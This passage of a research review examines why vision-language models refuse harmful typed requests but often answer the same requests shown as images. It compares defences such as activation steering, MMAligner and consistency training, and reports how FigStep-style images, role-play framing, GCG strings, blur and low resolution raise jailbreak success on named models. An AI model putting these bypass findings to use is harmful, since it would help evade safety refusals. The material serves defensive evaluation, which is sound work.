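An early paper on this problem, *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2024), traces refusals of harmful text to a band of layers and argues that an image's activations there are too far from those of text with the same meaning to trigger a refusal. Xu and colleagues had a VLM caption 20,531 photographs of subjects such as guns, alcohol and gore, then asked three models to describe the harmful content of either the photograph or the caption. Qwen-VL-Chat avoided a harmful answer for 86.9% of the gun captions but only 5.7% of the gun photographs. Its language model alone scored 86.4% on the captions, so visual training had left refusals of typed text intact. Part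 of the gap may come from the task, since describing a photograph of a beer is a routine task for a VLM.

In *MMAligner*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the mechanism by changing activations directly, rather than plotting inputs as Gong and colleagues did with FigStep. They used 972 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, each in a typed version and a version that moves part of the request into an image. LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 41.6% of the typed versions and 0.6% of the image versions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 82.0% and 49.8%. The researchers then took 20 harmless inputs with images and pushed the activation for each along the refusal direction until the model refused. They used the median push needed as the model's *refusal boundary*.

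On 50 further harmless inputs per model, a push of that size produced refusals 68% to 92% of the time. An equal push in the opposite direction produced 0% to 8%, and one at right angles 0% to 18%. The models can therefore still refuse when an image is present. The experiment doesn't establish that they recognise harm in the image, because all the pushed inputs were harmless. The positions of harmful inputs without a push are better evidence on that question. In Qwen2.5-VL, 91.6% of the typed versions lay beyond the boundary for typed inputs, but only 42.6% of the image versions lay beyond the one for image inputs.

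D'Incà and colleagues found what looks like the opposite problem in Gemma 3. Images of harmful and harmless scenes both scored high on the refusal direction, because the image itself added an offset that happened to point towards refusal. To continue the small example, suppose a harmless photograph has activation $(1, 1)$ and a harmful one $(3, 2)$. They score 1.4 and 3.4, so both look like requests to refuse. Subtracting the activation of a plain coloured image, say $(2, 1.5)$ with a score of 2.4, leaves scores of −1.0 for the harmless photograph and +1.0 for the harmful one.

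The two findings are compatible. MMAligner measures each input relative to the average harmless image input, which removes any offset that all images share. In both studies, harmful and harmless inputs still lie too close together once an image is involved. A high raw score can't be enough to cause a refusal, because Gemma 3 refused only 0.1% of the harmless photographs that scored so high.

The blank-image study by Zhang and colleagues adds causal evidence that an image with no content shifts the model's activations in a way that raises refusals. They averaged the change that a blank image made to Qwen3-VL-8B's activation at the last input token. Adding this change to the activations for 100 harmless typed requests with no image raised refusals from 44 to 65. Subtracting it when the same requests came with the blank image lowered refusals from 81 to 64. A random change of the same size had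 no clear effect in either case.

The offset's direction depends on how developers trained the model. Two of the 17 checkpoints in that study are versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B released with VLGuard. "Clean" is LLaVA retrained with the harmful examples removed from its visual data, and "Mixed" is LLaVA trained on data that includes VLGuard's refusals and answers.

| Checkpoint | Harmful refused, text only → blank image | Harmless refused, text only → blank image |
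|---|---|---|
| Clean | 61.8% → 29.3% | 20.9% → 4.8% |
| Mixed | 87.2% → 95.4% | 56.8% → 71.9% |

Adding an empty image made Clean much more likely to answer and Mixed more likely to refuse. Every refusal in VLGuard comes with an image, so Mixed may have learned to refuse more often when an image is present. Mixed was also no better than Clean at telling these typed requests apart ($d'$ of 0.96 against 1.11), although VLGuard training had improved $d'$ on the easier XSTest questions.

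To find out how the image affects refusals, Zhang and colleagues blocked all later tokens from attending to the image's tokens. The image had lowered Clean's refusal rate on harmful requests from 61.1% to 29.2%, and the block raised it back to 55.0%. They also tested whether a refusal score like the one above accounted for the change. For harmless requests, the score explained 81% of the change in Clean and 56% in Qwen3-VL-8B, but in Mixed it hardly moved while refusals rose by 15 points. A method that corrects only this score could therefore miss much of what an image does to a safety-trained model.

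### Subtracting the image's offset at run time

D'Incà and colleagues' remedy, MARS (Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering), leaves the weights alone and changes activations while the model runs. It needs no harmful images. It first averages the activations for randomly coloured images, $\mu_{\text{neu}}$, and subtracts that average from the activation of each new input, $h$. It then computes

$$s = \max\bigl(0, \langle h - \mu_{\text{neu}}, \hat d\, \rangle\bigr)\, \hat d, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \frac{r}{\lVert s \rVert + \epsilon}\, s,$$

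where $r$ is the distance from the corrected activation to the nearer of the two typed averages, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the corrected score is negative, $s$ is zero and nothing changes. If it is positive, the fraction cancels the length of $s$, and the activation moves a distance of about $r$ towards refusal. The score therefore acts as a switch: a barely positive score triggers the same rule as a large one. MARS makes this change at one layer, which it selects mainly with typed data, and only for the first token of the answer.

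The main test asked five models to caption 5,000 pairs of harmful and harmless images.

| Model | Harmful refused, before → MARS | Harmless refused, before → MARS | MARS without the subtraction, harmful / harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | 26.4% / 4.0% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 97.1% / 99.2% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 72.8% / 63.9% |
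| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | |

Without the subtraction, Molmo2 refused nearly everything, which is strong evidence that the offset is real and that coloured images estimate it well. The side effects vary by model. InternVL3.5 refused one harmless image in ten. Qwen3.5 refused few harmless images, but its accuracy on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, fell from 50.8% to 38.2%. D'Incà and colleagues attribute this loss of a quarter of its correct answers to "modest over-refusal", but the loss is not modest. The other four models kept their accuracy.

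These images show scenes. A second test, HADES, pairs unsafe typed instructions with harmful images that contain some related text. On HADES, MARS raised Qwen3-VL's refusals from 62.0% to 98.3%. Neither test puts a whole request in the picture, and D'Incà and colleagues report no FigStep results. A plain coloured image may also be a poor substitute for a page of words, which could have its own offset. Averaging over pictures of harmless text would be an easy variation to try.

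### Learning a direction that spares harmless requests

Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, also keep the weights frozen, but they train the vector they add. They use "safety drift" for cases where a harmless-sounding typed question becomes dangerous because of the image paired with it. To get the starting vector, they take the average activation for harmful typed requests the model refuses and subtract the average for risky image-and-text requests it fails to refuse.

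Adding this vector raised the tendency to refuse risky requests at many layers, but it usually did the same for harmless ones. At a few earlier layers, such as layer 16 of Qwen3-VL-8B, the effect on risky requests was much larger. Xiao and colleagues choose the layer and token position where that difference is greatest and call the vector found there $v_0$. They then train a new vector $v$, starting from $v_0$, with the loss

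$$\begin{aligned}
L(v) = {} & \lambda_1\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{risky}}\bigl[D(x; v_0) - D(x; v)\bigr]_+ + \lambda_2\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\bigl[D(x; v)\bigr] \\
& + \lambda_3\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{risky}}\bigl[R(x; v_0) - R(x; v)\bigr]_+ + \lambda_4\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid x; v)\bigr)\bigr].
\end{aligned}$$

Here $D$ is the relative change that the vector causes in a later layer, $R$ measures how likely the answer is to open with a refusal, $P$ is the model's output distribution, and $[a]_+$ means $a$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. The loss penalises any effect of $v$ on harmless requests, but on risky ones it penalises $v$ only if it has less effect than $v_0$. MARS checks each input to determine whether to intervene, whereas this method adds the same vector to every input and relies on training to make it have almost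 no effect on harmless ones.

Training used 300 harmful examples from VLSBench and 217 harmless ones from MM-Vet, a general benchmark, and took about half an hour on four GPUs. FigStep tests whole requests rendered as images, while MM-SafetyBench renders at most the key phrase. MME measures general ability.

| Model | FigStep ASR | MM-SafetyBench ASR | MME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.6% → 8.2% | 43.1% → 23.1% | 2390 → 2389 |
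| Gemma 3 12B | 31.8% → 1.0% | 68.7% → 20.1% | 2111 → 2084 |
| InternVL2-8B | 43.0% → 19.6% | 69.6% → 44.6% | 2177 → 2185 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.8% → 1.4% | 77.9% → 34.6% | 2082 → 2058 |

On Qwen3-VL-32B, the FigStep rate fell from 20.2% to 1.8%. The vector was trained on VLSBench's typed questions about scenes, but it also worked on requests written out in an image. This is some evidence that both kinds of failure pass through the same refusal mechanism. Training added little on FigStep, since the untrained $v_0$ already brought Qwen3-VL-8B to 12.6% and Gemma to 0%. For Gemma, training mainly helped by restoring the MM-Vet score, which $v_0$ alone cut from 62.8 to 56.0 and the trained vector brought back to 62.3. MM-Vet also supplied the harmless training examples, so MME is the fairer check on general ability.

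Xiao and colleagues report that steering raised the share of Qwen3-VL-8B's replies that were both safe and helpful from 38.2% to 69.9% on SIUO, a benchmark of texts and images that are harmless separately but risky together. Many of the safe replies therefore did more than refuse. However, the paper doesn't report how many harmless requests the steered models refused, and SIUO doesn't measure whether the model would still answer a harmless list heading drawn in FigStep's format.

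### Training activations across the boundary

MMAligner changes the weights, using LoRA, so the model needs no extra step when it runs. This matters for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can simply leave out a run-time correction. Its loss for harmful image inputs contains no refusal text. Let $\delta(x)$ be an input's score, measured from the average harmless image input, minus the refusal boundary, so that $\delta$ is positive on the refusing side. The loss is

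$$L_{\text{harmful}} = 0.5\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ln(1 + e^{-\delta(x)})\bigr] + 0.05\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0, \delta(x))^2\bigr].$$

The first term pulls harmful inputs across the boundary, and the second stops them from going too far. At the boundary, where $\delta = 0$, the first term still equals $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and keeps pulling, although Zhang, Li and colleagues call it a "hard" lower bound whose penalty vanishes there. The gradients of the two terms cancel where $0.5/(1 + e^{\delta}) = 0.1\,\delta$, which gives $\delta \approx 1.2$, so training draws each harmful input to a point slightly past the boundary.

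A second loss holds harmless image inputs in place. If $e(x)$ is the original activation and $\tilde e(x)$ the new one, it is

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert \tilde e(x) - e(x) \rVert^2\bigr] + \lVert \tilde\mu - \mu \rVert^2 + \lVert \tilde\sigma - \sigma \rVert^2,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and variance of the activations in a training batch. Training alternates between the two losses at a single layer. Removing the second term of the harmful loss kept refusals at 100% but lowered general ability on all four models, most of all on Llama 3.2 Vision.

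After training on 200 pairs from MM-SafetyBench, the four models each refused at least 99.2% of the benchmark's remaining harmful image requests. The FigStep test was much smaller and, judging by the published percentages, appears to have used 22 images. The original models refused between zero and five of these, and the trained models refused all 22. With so few images, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 13% at 95% confidence. MM-SafetyBench images also contain key phrases drawn as text, so the models had probably seen black letters on white during training.

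After ordinary safety fine-tuning on the same 200 examples, LLaVA-1.5 refused none of the 22 FigStep images. Training only the connector, with refusals as targets and a penalty for changing harmless answers, raised that to 17. This is consistent with part of the fault lying in how the connector passes the image to the language model. But connector training also lowered performance on MMBench, a general benchmark, by about 10%, compared with about 1% for MMAligner. MMAligner's refusals also survived later training better. After training on 1,000 ordinary LLaVA examples, the four models still refused an average of 83% of the harmful requests with MMAligner, compared with 44% with ordinary safety fine-tuning.

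Some of the other comparisons are less reliable. The baseline that Zhang, Li and colleagues call SafeVLM shifts activations at run time, but *Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, 2024) used that name for a method that trains an added projector, extra tokens and a risk classifier. The DREAM baseline is a simplified version because the original code was not available.

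Zhang, Li and colleagues report that the models refused 0% to 3.3% of harmless image inputs after training, compared with 0% to 1.7% before. Judging by these percentages, the test probably used 20 prompts with three tries each. The low rates are reassuring about ordinary use but are weak evidence about harmless pictures of text. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) is a suitable test for those, because it draws harmful and harmless instructions as images and sends both with the same typed request to describe the image. Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Zhang, Li and colleagues used it.

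Xu and colleagues intervene earlier, in the visual training that connects the image encoder to the language model. Their *text-guided alignment* retrieves text related to each training image and uses it to steer the image's activations towards those of the text. They report that the model then refuses harmful images without any safety training on images, and that its general performance is maintained. Their diagnosis concerns photographs and captions, but the method would suit images of text unusually well because the exact matching text is already known.

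| Method | What it changes | Test on whole rendered requests | Harmless inputs refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | Activations at run time | None reported | 0.6% to 10.3% of images |
| Xiao and colleagues | Activations at run time, with a trained vector | FigStep, 500 images | Not reported |
| MMAligner | Weights, after visual training | FigStep, about 22 images | 0% to 3.3% on a small set |
| Text-guided alignment | Weights, during visual training | Diagnosis used photographs | Not part of the diagnosis |

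### Matching the answers instead

MARS, MMAligner and Xiao and colleagues' method all depend on choosing a layer and a direction, and the refusal score didn't explain what a blank image does to the VLGuard-trained LLaVA. A *consistency objective* avoids both choices by comparing what the model writes. Let $x_T$ be a typed request, $x_R$ its rendered twin, $p_0$ the original model and $p_\theta$ the model in training. The simplest version is

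$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x_T, x_R)}\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_0(\cdot \mid x_T)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_R)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The original model acts as the teacher and reads the typed request, while the model in training acts as the student and reads a picture of the same text. The student learns to match the teacher's response, which is a refusal for a harmful request and a helpful answer for a harmless one. Nobody has to write target answers or label which requests are harmful, but the training set needs both kinds. A model that refused every picture of text would incur a large penalty on the harmless pairs.

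The order of the two distributions matters. Suppose the first token either opens a refusal or opens an answer, and the teacher refuses with probability 0.99 while the student refuses with probability 0.5. The loss above, called forward KL, is

$$0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.5} + 0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.5} \approx 0.64.$$

Reversing the order gives

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} \approx 1.61.$$

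Reverse KL penalizes the student more than forward KL does, because the student puts half its probability on an answer to which the teacher assigns almost none. *SafeSteer* (2026), which trains text models to imitate a copy of themselves steered towards refusal, found that reverse KL taught refusals better than forward KL.

No published study appears to have trained a model with this objective on typed harmful requests and the same requests rendered as images. The closest safety work uses typed text on both sides. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) gives the teacher a direct harmful request and the student the same request in a jailbreak, such as a role-play. It trains on 100 such pairs and tests on another 100. In the same scheme, the student could receive an image of the request instead of the jailbreak.

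*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) targets models that keep complying once they have started, which FigStep's unfinished lists may encourage. The student generates its own answer to the attacked prompt, and a reverse KL loss at each token trains it to match a teacher that sees the clean prompt. The resulting models were more likely to refuse after a compliant opening than models trained with an earlier form of adversarial training, but they still refused some harmless requests.

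### Evidence from ordinary tasks

The closest evidence on images of text comes from mathematics and general knowledge. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same questions as typed text and as images. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when they were typed and 30.7% when they were images. When it copied out the text from the images and then answered from the copy in a separate step, it scored 94.8%, so it could read the images well enough.

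Rendering the questions as images mainly shortened the answers. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 617 characters on typed GSM8K problems and 32 on rendered ones, so it had stopped working through the steps. Sun and colleagues also sorted 5,245 errors by type. Calculation errors rose from 11.1% of the total with typed input to 16.7% with images, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed. They conclude that image input suppresses reasoning without removing knowledge. Skipping the steps could also weaken refusals in a model that reasons about a request before declining it, but they did not test harmful requests.

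Their fix was to collect each model's own correct answers to typed questions, with the reasoning, and train it to give those answers to the rendered versions. They used LoRA on the language model and kept the image encoder frozen. This is closely related to the consistency objective. If $y$ is an answer sampled from the teacher, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_0(\cdot \mid x_T)}\bigl[-\ln p_\theta(y \mid x_R)\bigr] = \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_0(\cdot \mid x_T)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_R)\bigr) + H\bigl(p_0(\cdot \mid x_T)\bigr).$$

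The last term is the entropy of the teacher's answers, which doesn't depend on the student. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers to typed requests, paired with pictures of those requests, therefore minimises the forward KL, except that the answers are filtered for correctness.

Training on GSM8K raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on rendered problems from 30.7% to 92.7%, and on typed problems from 93.6% to 94.1%. Training only the image encoder raised accuracy on rendered problems to 85.3%. InternVL3-8B's accuracy on rendered questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 33.9% to 68.0% after training on the same GSM8K problems. If refusals transferred as readily, a few thousand harmless and harmful pairs might be enough to close most of the gap in refusals between typed and rendered requests.

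### Copying the typed version's mistakes

A student that copies its teacher perfectly refuses exactly what the teacher refuses. In the MMAligner experiment, LLaVA-1.5 refused 41.6% of the typed harmful requests and 0.6% of the image versions, so perfect consistency would raise its refusals of the image versions only to 41.6%. Unnecessary refusals would carry over too. In the blank-image study, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 50.3% of the harmless but risky-sounding requests as plain text, and a perfectly consistent model would refuse the image versions just as often.

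Filtering the teacher's answers helps only as far as someone can tell which ones are right. This is easy for arithmetic, but filtering made little difference there. In one comparison, training on all of the answers to typed problems gave 91.3% accuracy on rendered problems, against 92.6% for training on the correct ones alone. The model had answered more than 90% of the typed problems correctly, so there was little to filter out. More than half of LLaVA's answers to typed harmful requests would be bad targets for teaching refusal. Removing them requires judging which requests deserve a refusal, which turns the method into safety fine-tuning on answers that the model wrote itself.

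The gap between typed and rendered performance can also shrink because typed performance gets worse. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on MMLU, the accuracy gap shrank from 7.4 points to 0.5, mostly because typed accuracy fell from 78.4% to 72.2%. Rendered accuracy rose only from 71.0% to 71.7%. The equivalent in safety training would be a refusal gap near zero because the model had started to answer harmful typed requests. Keeping the teacher fixed doesn't prevent this, since the student's weights also handle typed input. Including typed requests in the training, with the original model's answers as targets, would directly penalise changes in how the student answers them.

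## Whether the refusal holds for new fonts, layouts, image quality and scripts

Every dataset of rendered requests has a particular visual style, so a model trained only on FigStep's images could learn to refuse based on their template instead of what the text requests. Users can send the same words as a photographed note, a small screenshot or a page in another alphabet. A *held-out rendering* is a font, layout, image quality or script absent from the training images.

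No published study appears to have trained a VLM to refuse requests in some renderings, tested it on others and checked that it could read the new ones. Most of the available evidence comes from models whose developers trained refusals in other, often undisclosed, ways. It shows which changes to an image can make a model stop refusing, but is only indirect evidence of how far refusal training on images would generalise.

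### What a held-out test would need

*Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether VLMs can identify the typography of a text, provides a ready-made set of text styles. It uses 26 fonts, eight sizes, four styles and eight colours, with separate fonts for Chinese, Arabic and Devanagari, and enforces a minimum contrast between letters and background. A researcher could train on some of these fonts and test on the others, but the split should separate whole families of fonts. Arial and Helvetica Neue look so alike that telling them apart is one of the benchmark's hard questions, so one is hardly a new font for a model trained on the other.

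Refusal tests should include scans and screenshots as well as rendered text, because results on rendered text alone might be a poor guide to how models respond to the others. On ordinary tasks, Sun and colleagues found that the gap between typed and visual input was much smaller for real document pages than for rendered text, and some models did better on the pages than on typed text.

The reading check matters because a model can have a low attack success rate just by misreading requests. Suppose a trained model gets 200 harmful requests in a font from its training set. It reads them all, refuses 180 and answers 20. Given the same requests in handwriting, it misreads 160, refuses 20 and answers 20. The attack success rate is 10% both times, but the model refused 90% of the requests it could read in the familiar font and only 50% of those it could read in handwriting.

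Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMJailBench*, make a correction of this kind. They sent the same harmful instructions to 16 models as typed text and as pictures, and calculated

$$\text{conditional ASR} = \frac{N_{\text{success}}}{N - N_{\text{misread}}}.$$

The models answered 50.7% of the typed instructions and 40.6% of those rendered as images. An AI judge decided that they had misunderstood 0.4% of the typed instructions and 4.1% of the rendered ones. Without those cases, the rates are 50.9% and 42.3%, so misunderstanding explains only about 1.5 points of the 10-point difference.

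The judge had to infer from each reply whether the model had understood the image, and a refusal provides little evidence of that. Downer and colleagues have the same problem because they count every refusal as a sign of understanding. A model that refused whenever it couldn't read an image would therefore appear to read every image. Asking the model to transcribe each image in a separate conversation would avoid this, although a model may read more carefully when its only task is to copy.

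Researchers also need to run the same test on the original model, because Li and colleagues found that ten open VLMs refused between 61% and 100% of rendered requests without extra training. The test needs harmless requests in every style, because a typeface could become a cue for refusal, as Chen and colleagues found with the first word of a question.

### The nearest existing tests

Among published training runs, the DREAM method comes closest to showing that refusal holds for a new format. Its models had very likely not seen FigStep's format in training, yet they refused most of the harmful images and few of the harmless ones. But that test covered only one font and one layout. Fine-tuning on FigStep images alone also partly protected against another image attack, though that attack differed from FigStep in content as well as appearance.

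*Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned VLM answered 3.9% of the harmful requests in MM-SafetyBench, 0.4% of those in VLGuard and none in FigStep. These sets look very different, so the refusals weren't tied to a single visual style. But, as with VLGuard's zero on FigStep, we can't tell from these rates alone whether the model recognised the harm.

*SelfGuard* has the best-controlled test of new typography. It uses FigStep images with altered lettering, but it tests detectors rather than a VLM's own refusals. The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful input above a random harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

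| Detector | Harmless inputs are ordinary pictures | Harmless inputs are also pictures of text |
|---|---|---|
| SelfGuard | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| HiddenDetect, 13B | 0.967 | 0.592 |
| HiddenDetect, 7B | 0.810 | 0.170 |
| JailDAM | 0.826 | 0.545 |

HiddenDetect is the most relevant of these because it looks for signs of refusal in a VLM's activations. It seemed to work well on the altered FigStep images until the harmless inputs looked the same. The 7B version then scored the harmless image higher than the harmful one in 83% of comparisons. The harmless questions were alarming-sounding ones from XSTest, so HiddenDetect may have been reacting to individual words.

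Two details make SelfGuard's near-perfect score less convincing. First, its harmless pictures came with an instruction to answer the question in the image, whereas FigStep's standard instruction asks the model to fill in a list. If the harmful pictures kept that instruction, a detector could separate the two groups from the typed instruction alone. Second, SelfGuard wrongly flagged 18% of harmless inputs with alarming wording in another test, which makes its almost perfect separation of the alarmingly worded XSTest questions suspicious.

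### FigStep in other fonts and colours

Gong and colleagues tried two alternatives to FigStep's standard image, one they call "random" and one in handwriting. They used 50 questions and scored the responses with their automatic judge, which counts fewer successes than human readers do.

| Image | LLaVA | MiniGPT4 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72% | 72% | 64% |
| Random | 68% | 46% | 40% |
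| Handwritten | 64% | 22% | 30% |

LLaVA's decline from 36 successes to 32 could easily be chance, but MiniGPT4's decline from 36 to 11 is too large for that. Gong and colleagues attribute the differences to how well each model recognises images. If they are right, MiniGPT4 was no more cautious about handwritten requests but couldn't read many of them. This is plausible, but they didn't count refusals and misreadings separately.

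Other changes had less effect. With letters in almost the same colour as the background, the success rates were 64%, 68% and 52%. Large, bold letters stay readable through a lot of noise, so strong random noise left LLaVA at 92% by the human count and lowered MiniGPT4 only from 90% to 86% and CogVLM from 82% to 76%.

These models had no training in refusing requests shown as images, so the figures describe the attack more than any defence. They do show how a held-out test could mislead. If someone trained MiniGPT4 to refuse standard FigStep images and then reported a 20% attack success rate on handwritten ones, the refusal would seem to have generalised, even though the rate was already 22% without that training.

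Unusual lettering doesn't necessarily weaken a refusal if the image is sharp. *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* includes a small test of deliberately awkward typography on ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.6. On sharp images, the attack succeeded 3.8% of the time, about the same as the 4.7% for ordinary lettering.

### Twelve font sizes

*Reading Between the Pixels*, a study by Cisco researchers, varied text size much more systematically. The researchers drew 1,000 harmful prompts in black on white at twelve sizes, from 6 to 28 pixels. The prompts already contained attack wording. Just over half were conventional jailbreaks, and 23% used GCG, which adds a computer-optimised string of characters to break a refusal. GPT-4o judged the replies and counted any information that might help someone with harmful intent, even if surrounded by warnings.

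| Input | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |
| 6 pixels | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 8 pixels | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| 10 pixels | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| 20 pixels | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| 28 pixels | 5.7% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 46.0% |

Success rates rise steeply up to about 10 pixels and then level off. Small differences above that size mean little, since Qwen3-VL's rate at 20 pixels changed from 48.2% to 43.4% when the researchers reran that condition as the baseline for a second experiment. When the models can read the text easily, its size seems to make almost no difference to whether they refuse.

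Typed prompts succeeded more often than images on GPT-4o (36% against 8% at the best font size) and Claude (47% against 22%). Qwen3-VL showed no clear difference. The researchers also describe Mistral's two rates as comparable, but with 1,000 prompts, the gap between 85.0% for typed prompts and 75.5% for images at their best is too large to be due to chance.

This is the reverse of the FigStep result, partly because of how the prompts are worded. GCG strings were optimised as typed text, and rendering them as images replaces the tokens they were designed to exploit with image patches. On GPT-4o, the GCG prompts' success rate fell from 76.4% when typed to 4.9% when rendered. They make up less than a quarter of the prompts but account for nearly 60% of the difference between typed and rendered input on that model. On Claude, the drop extends beyond GCG prompts, as the success rate of conventional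 jailbreaks also fell, from 42.8% to 21.0%.

Models may also give less weight to instructions in an image than to typed ones. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), six VLMs followed simple harmless instructions almost every time in either form. When a typed instruction conflicted with one in an image, the models were between 2 and 300 times more likely to follow the typed one. Many jailbreaks rely on instructions, such as to play a role or begin with a certain phrase, so putting them in an image could weaken them. FigStep types its instruction and puts only the subject in the image, which may be why using an image makes it more effective. But the prompts in the Cisco experiment didn't conflict with the typed instruction, so this explanation is still a guess.

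### Distance between a picture and its text

The same study tested whether a separate model could predict which pictures would succeed. A *multimodal embedding model* turns both text and images into vectors in a shared space, where related items should lie close together. For a prompt $p$ and its picture $I$, the researchers scaled both vectors to length 1 and measured

$$d(p, I) = \lVert \hat e_{\text{image}}(I) - \hat e_{\text{text}}(p) \rVert_2.$$

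With the embedding model JinaCLIP, larger text produced a vector more like that of the typed prompt. The average distance between the two vectors fell from 1.265 at 6 pixels to 1.090 at 28 pixels. For vectors of length 1, $d^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $d$ is the distance and $\theta$ is the angle between them, so this corresponds to a rise in cosine similarity from 0.20 to 0.41.

Across the twelve sizes, attacks succeeded more often on every model when the embedding distance was smaller. The correlations between distance and success rate were between −0.71 and −0.80 with JinaCLIP and between −0.81 and −0.93 with a second embedding model. The researchers conclude that embedding distance reliably predicts attack success.

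The font-size data suggest only that the distance mainly distinguishes legible pictures from illegible ones. Most of the relationship comes from the two smallest sizes, where the pictures are hard to read. Without them, the published JinaCLIP averages give a correlation of +0.21 for GPT-4o, +0.80 for Claude, −0.13 for Mistral and −0.57 for Qwen3-VL. These numbers are unstable because they come from ten points on a nearly flat curve, and 10-pixel text accounts for most of Claude's correlation. The distance would be a convenient way to check a training set for unreadable images, but it is a poor guide to whether a model will refuse a request that it can read.

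The second experiment altered the 20-pixel pictures in several ways.

| Change to the picture | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 43.4% |
| Inverted colours | 5.4% | 17.4% | 74.0% | 43.5% |
| Noise | 5.1% | 16.6% | 74.4% | 41.8% |
| Moderate blur | 5.5% | 14.9% | 73.5% | 38.3% |
| Rotation by 30° | 6.1% | 8.3% | 37.7% | 24.9% |
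| Heavy blur | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |

None of these changes made the attack clearly more successful. Colour and noise had little effect, while rotation and heavy blur reduced the success rate. Rotation more than halved the attack's success rate against Claude, although the study describes Claude as relatively stable under rotation.

In a follow-up, Cisco examined why the altered pictures failed, using 50 prompts that had worked on both GPT-4o and Claude as typed text but failed on both as degraded pictures. With 6-pixel text, GPT-4o had trouble reading 35 of the 50 prompts and refused only 10. With heavy blur, Claude returned an empty reply 39 times. Claude's fall to 0.7% is therefore weak evidence of its willingness to refuse blurred requests.

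Rotation gave a more encouraging result. With the text turned by 90°, 28 of GPT-4o's failures and 27 of Claude's were refusals. Rotation is the closest these experiments come to changing the layout. Nobody seems to have kept the words constant and compared a paragraph with, for example, a form, a slide or a speech bubble.

### Degraded images that a model can still read

*Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* found that harmful answers were most common at intermediate image resolutions. Its researchers put 770 harmful requests into a role-play, drew each one at nine resolutions, and also had every model transcribe the images. At the lowest resolution, the models could read almost nothing and gave almost no harmful answers. At the highest, they read about 99% of the characters, and several refused at least as often as they did with typed text.

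| Model | Typed | Sharpest image | Worst resolution | Characters read at the worst resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.9% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.7% | 2.1% | 32.5% | 84.9% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 17.3% | 4.7% | 47.1% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.4% | 35.1% | 67.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 48.1% | 57.5% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4.5V | 29.2% | 58.3% | 66.7% | 97.2% |

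Claude gave no harmful answers to the typed requests or the sharpest images, but it answered 42.9% of the requests at a moderately low resolution, where it could still transcribe most of the text. GLM-4.5V, however, answered twice as many requests when they were shown as sharp images as when they were typed, so sharpness alone didn't restore its refusals.

Poor image quality seems to have a modest effect by itself but to make an existing jailbreak much stronger. For requests without the role-play, degrading the picture raised Doubao's rate from 3.5% to 9.2% and Qwen3-VL's from 3.1% to 11.7%. With the role-play, it raised Doubao's rate from 5.2% to 47.1% and Qwen3-VL's from 35.1% to 67.4%.

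The researchers also tested Doubao and Qwen3-VL on images damaged in other ways. On clean images, the success rates were 3.5% for Doubao and 8.1% for Qwen3-VL. Blur raised them to 46.9% and 64.9%. Noise, distortion, missing patches and other changes had smaller effects, with rates between 9.5% and 17.8%.

Average accuracy is an incomplete measure of how well the models could read the degraded text. A separate text-recognition tool got only 68% of the characters right. The VLMs did better, possibly because they can guess a damaged word from the words around it. Even 92% accuracy could mean that a model read most pictures perfectly and a few not at all, or that it missed a few letters in every one. The average therefore doesn't show whether the model had read the harmful words in the requests it answered, which matters more than its overall accuracy.

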